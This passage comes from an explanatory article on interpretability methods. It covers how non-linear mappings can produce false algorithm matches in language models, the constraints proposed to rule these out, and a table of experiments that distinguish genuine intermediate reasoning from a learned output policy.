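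The reason is similar to the problem with powerful probes. If an activation preserves the whole input, a complex enough mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and then select an activation that makes the network output it. The mapping has then carried out the algorithm itself, though the network may never have used it.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. On the task from the Anna and Tom sentence, flexible non-linear mappings perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. But the match failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the mappings' training data.

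Researchers have proposed several constraints to rule out such matches:

- *Use only linear mappings.* In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also do part of the work. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can also exploit a neuron that normally has no effect on the output, much like the dormant path described earlier.
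- *Weigh accuracy against complexity.* A match means less if the mapping is complicated, or if it works as well on a random network. Nobody has found a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.
- *Test on new inputs.* A mapping should work for names, wordings and questions it wasn't trained on. This is the constraint that exposed the false matches in random models.
- *Give each intermediate result its own place.* *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each result. A stricter definition assigns each one to a separate part of the network.

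Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone explains the normal behaviour, and the two explanations are equally small. Researchers can show that both units matter by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0.

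These constraints help show which internal experiments to trust. Anthropic's swap of France for China does well by this standard because the researchers didn't search for directions that gave the right answers, and the same swap worked for different questions. The swap doesn't identify Claude's whole algorithm, but researchers can show that a model uses an intermediate result without identifying a unique algorithm, as long as every explanation that passes the tests includes that result. The XOR network fails this condition because its competing explanations involve different intermediate results.

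### What each hypothesis predicts

In the table, "learned policy" means a mapping that doesn't compute the steps its text describes. In the broader sense, any system that reasons is also a learned policy, so a sceptic could still apply the term to a network that responds correctly to every swap. A dash means that the hypothesis makes no particular prediction.

| Test | Builds intermediate results and goals | Backtracks because it detects errors | Runs a learned output policy | Can the result separate them? |
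|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the activations | The result or goal is readable before the model needs it | An error is readable before "Wait" | Either may be readable without being used | No |
| Swap an intermediate result or goal inside the model | The answer, or the text leading to the goal, changes to match | — | No consistent match on new problems | Yes, if the swap also works on new problems and wasn't fitted to the answer |
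| Reverse the internal error signal | — | The model rechecks sound steps and leaves faulty ones | Rechecking still depends on style, length or apparent difficulty | Yes, if general doubt doesn't have the same effect |
| Change or remove a written step | The answer changes, unless the model has the result from elsewhere | The model may notice the change and repair it | The answer may follow the new text or ignore it | Rarely, because all three allow several outcomes |
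| Force an early answer | The answer improves as the needed results form | Later checks correct some wrong first answers | The answer may be settled before the steps | Only partly, because checking a right answer doesn't change it |
| Reword the problem | The answer stays the same | — | The answer stays the same if training covered similar wordings | No, if it stays the same; a failure counts against a general method |
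| Pose an unfamiliar kind of problem | The model combines steps it knows in new ways | Rechecking follows new kinds of error | Performance falls where training gives no close match | Only if researchers know what the training covered |
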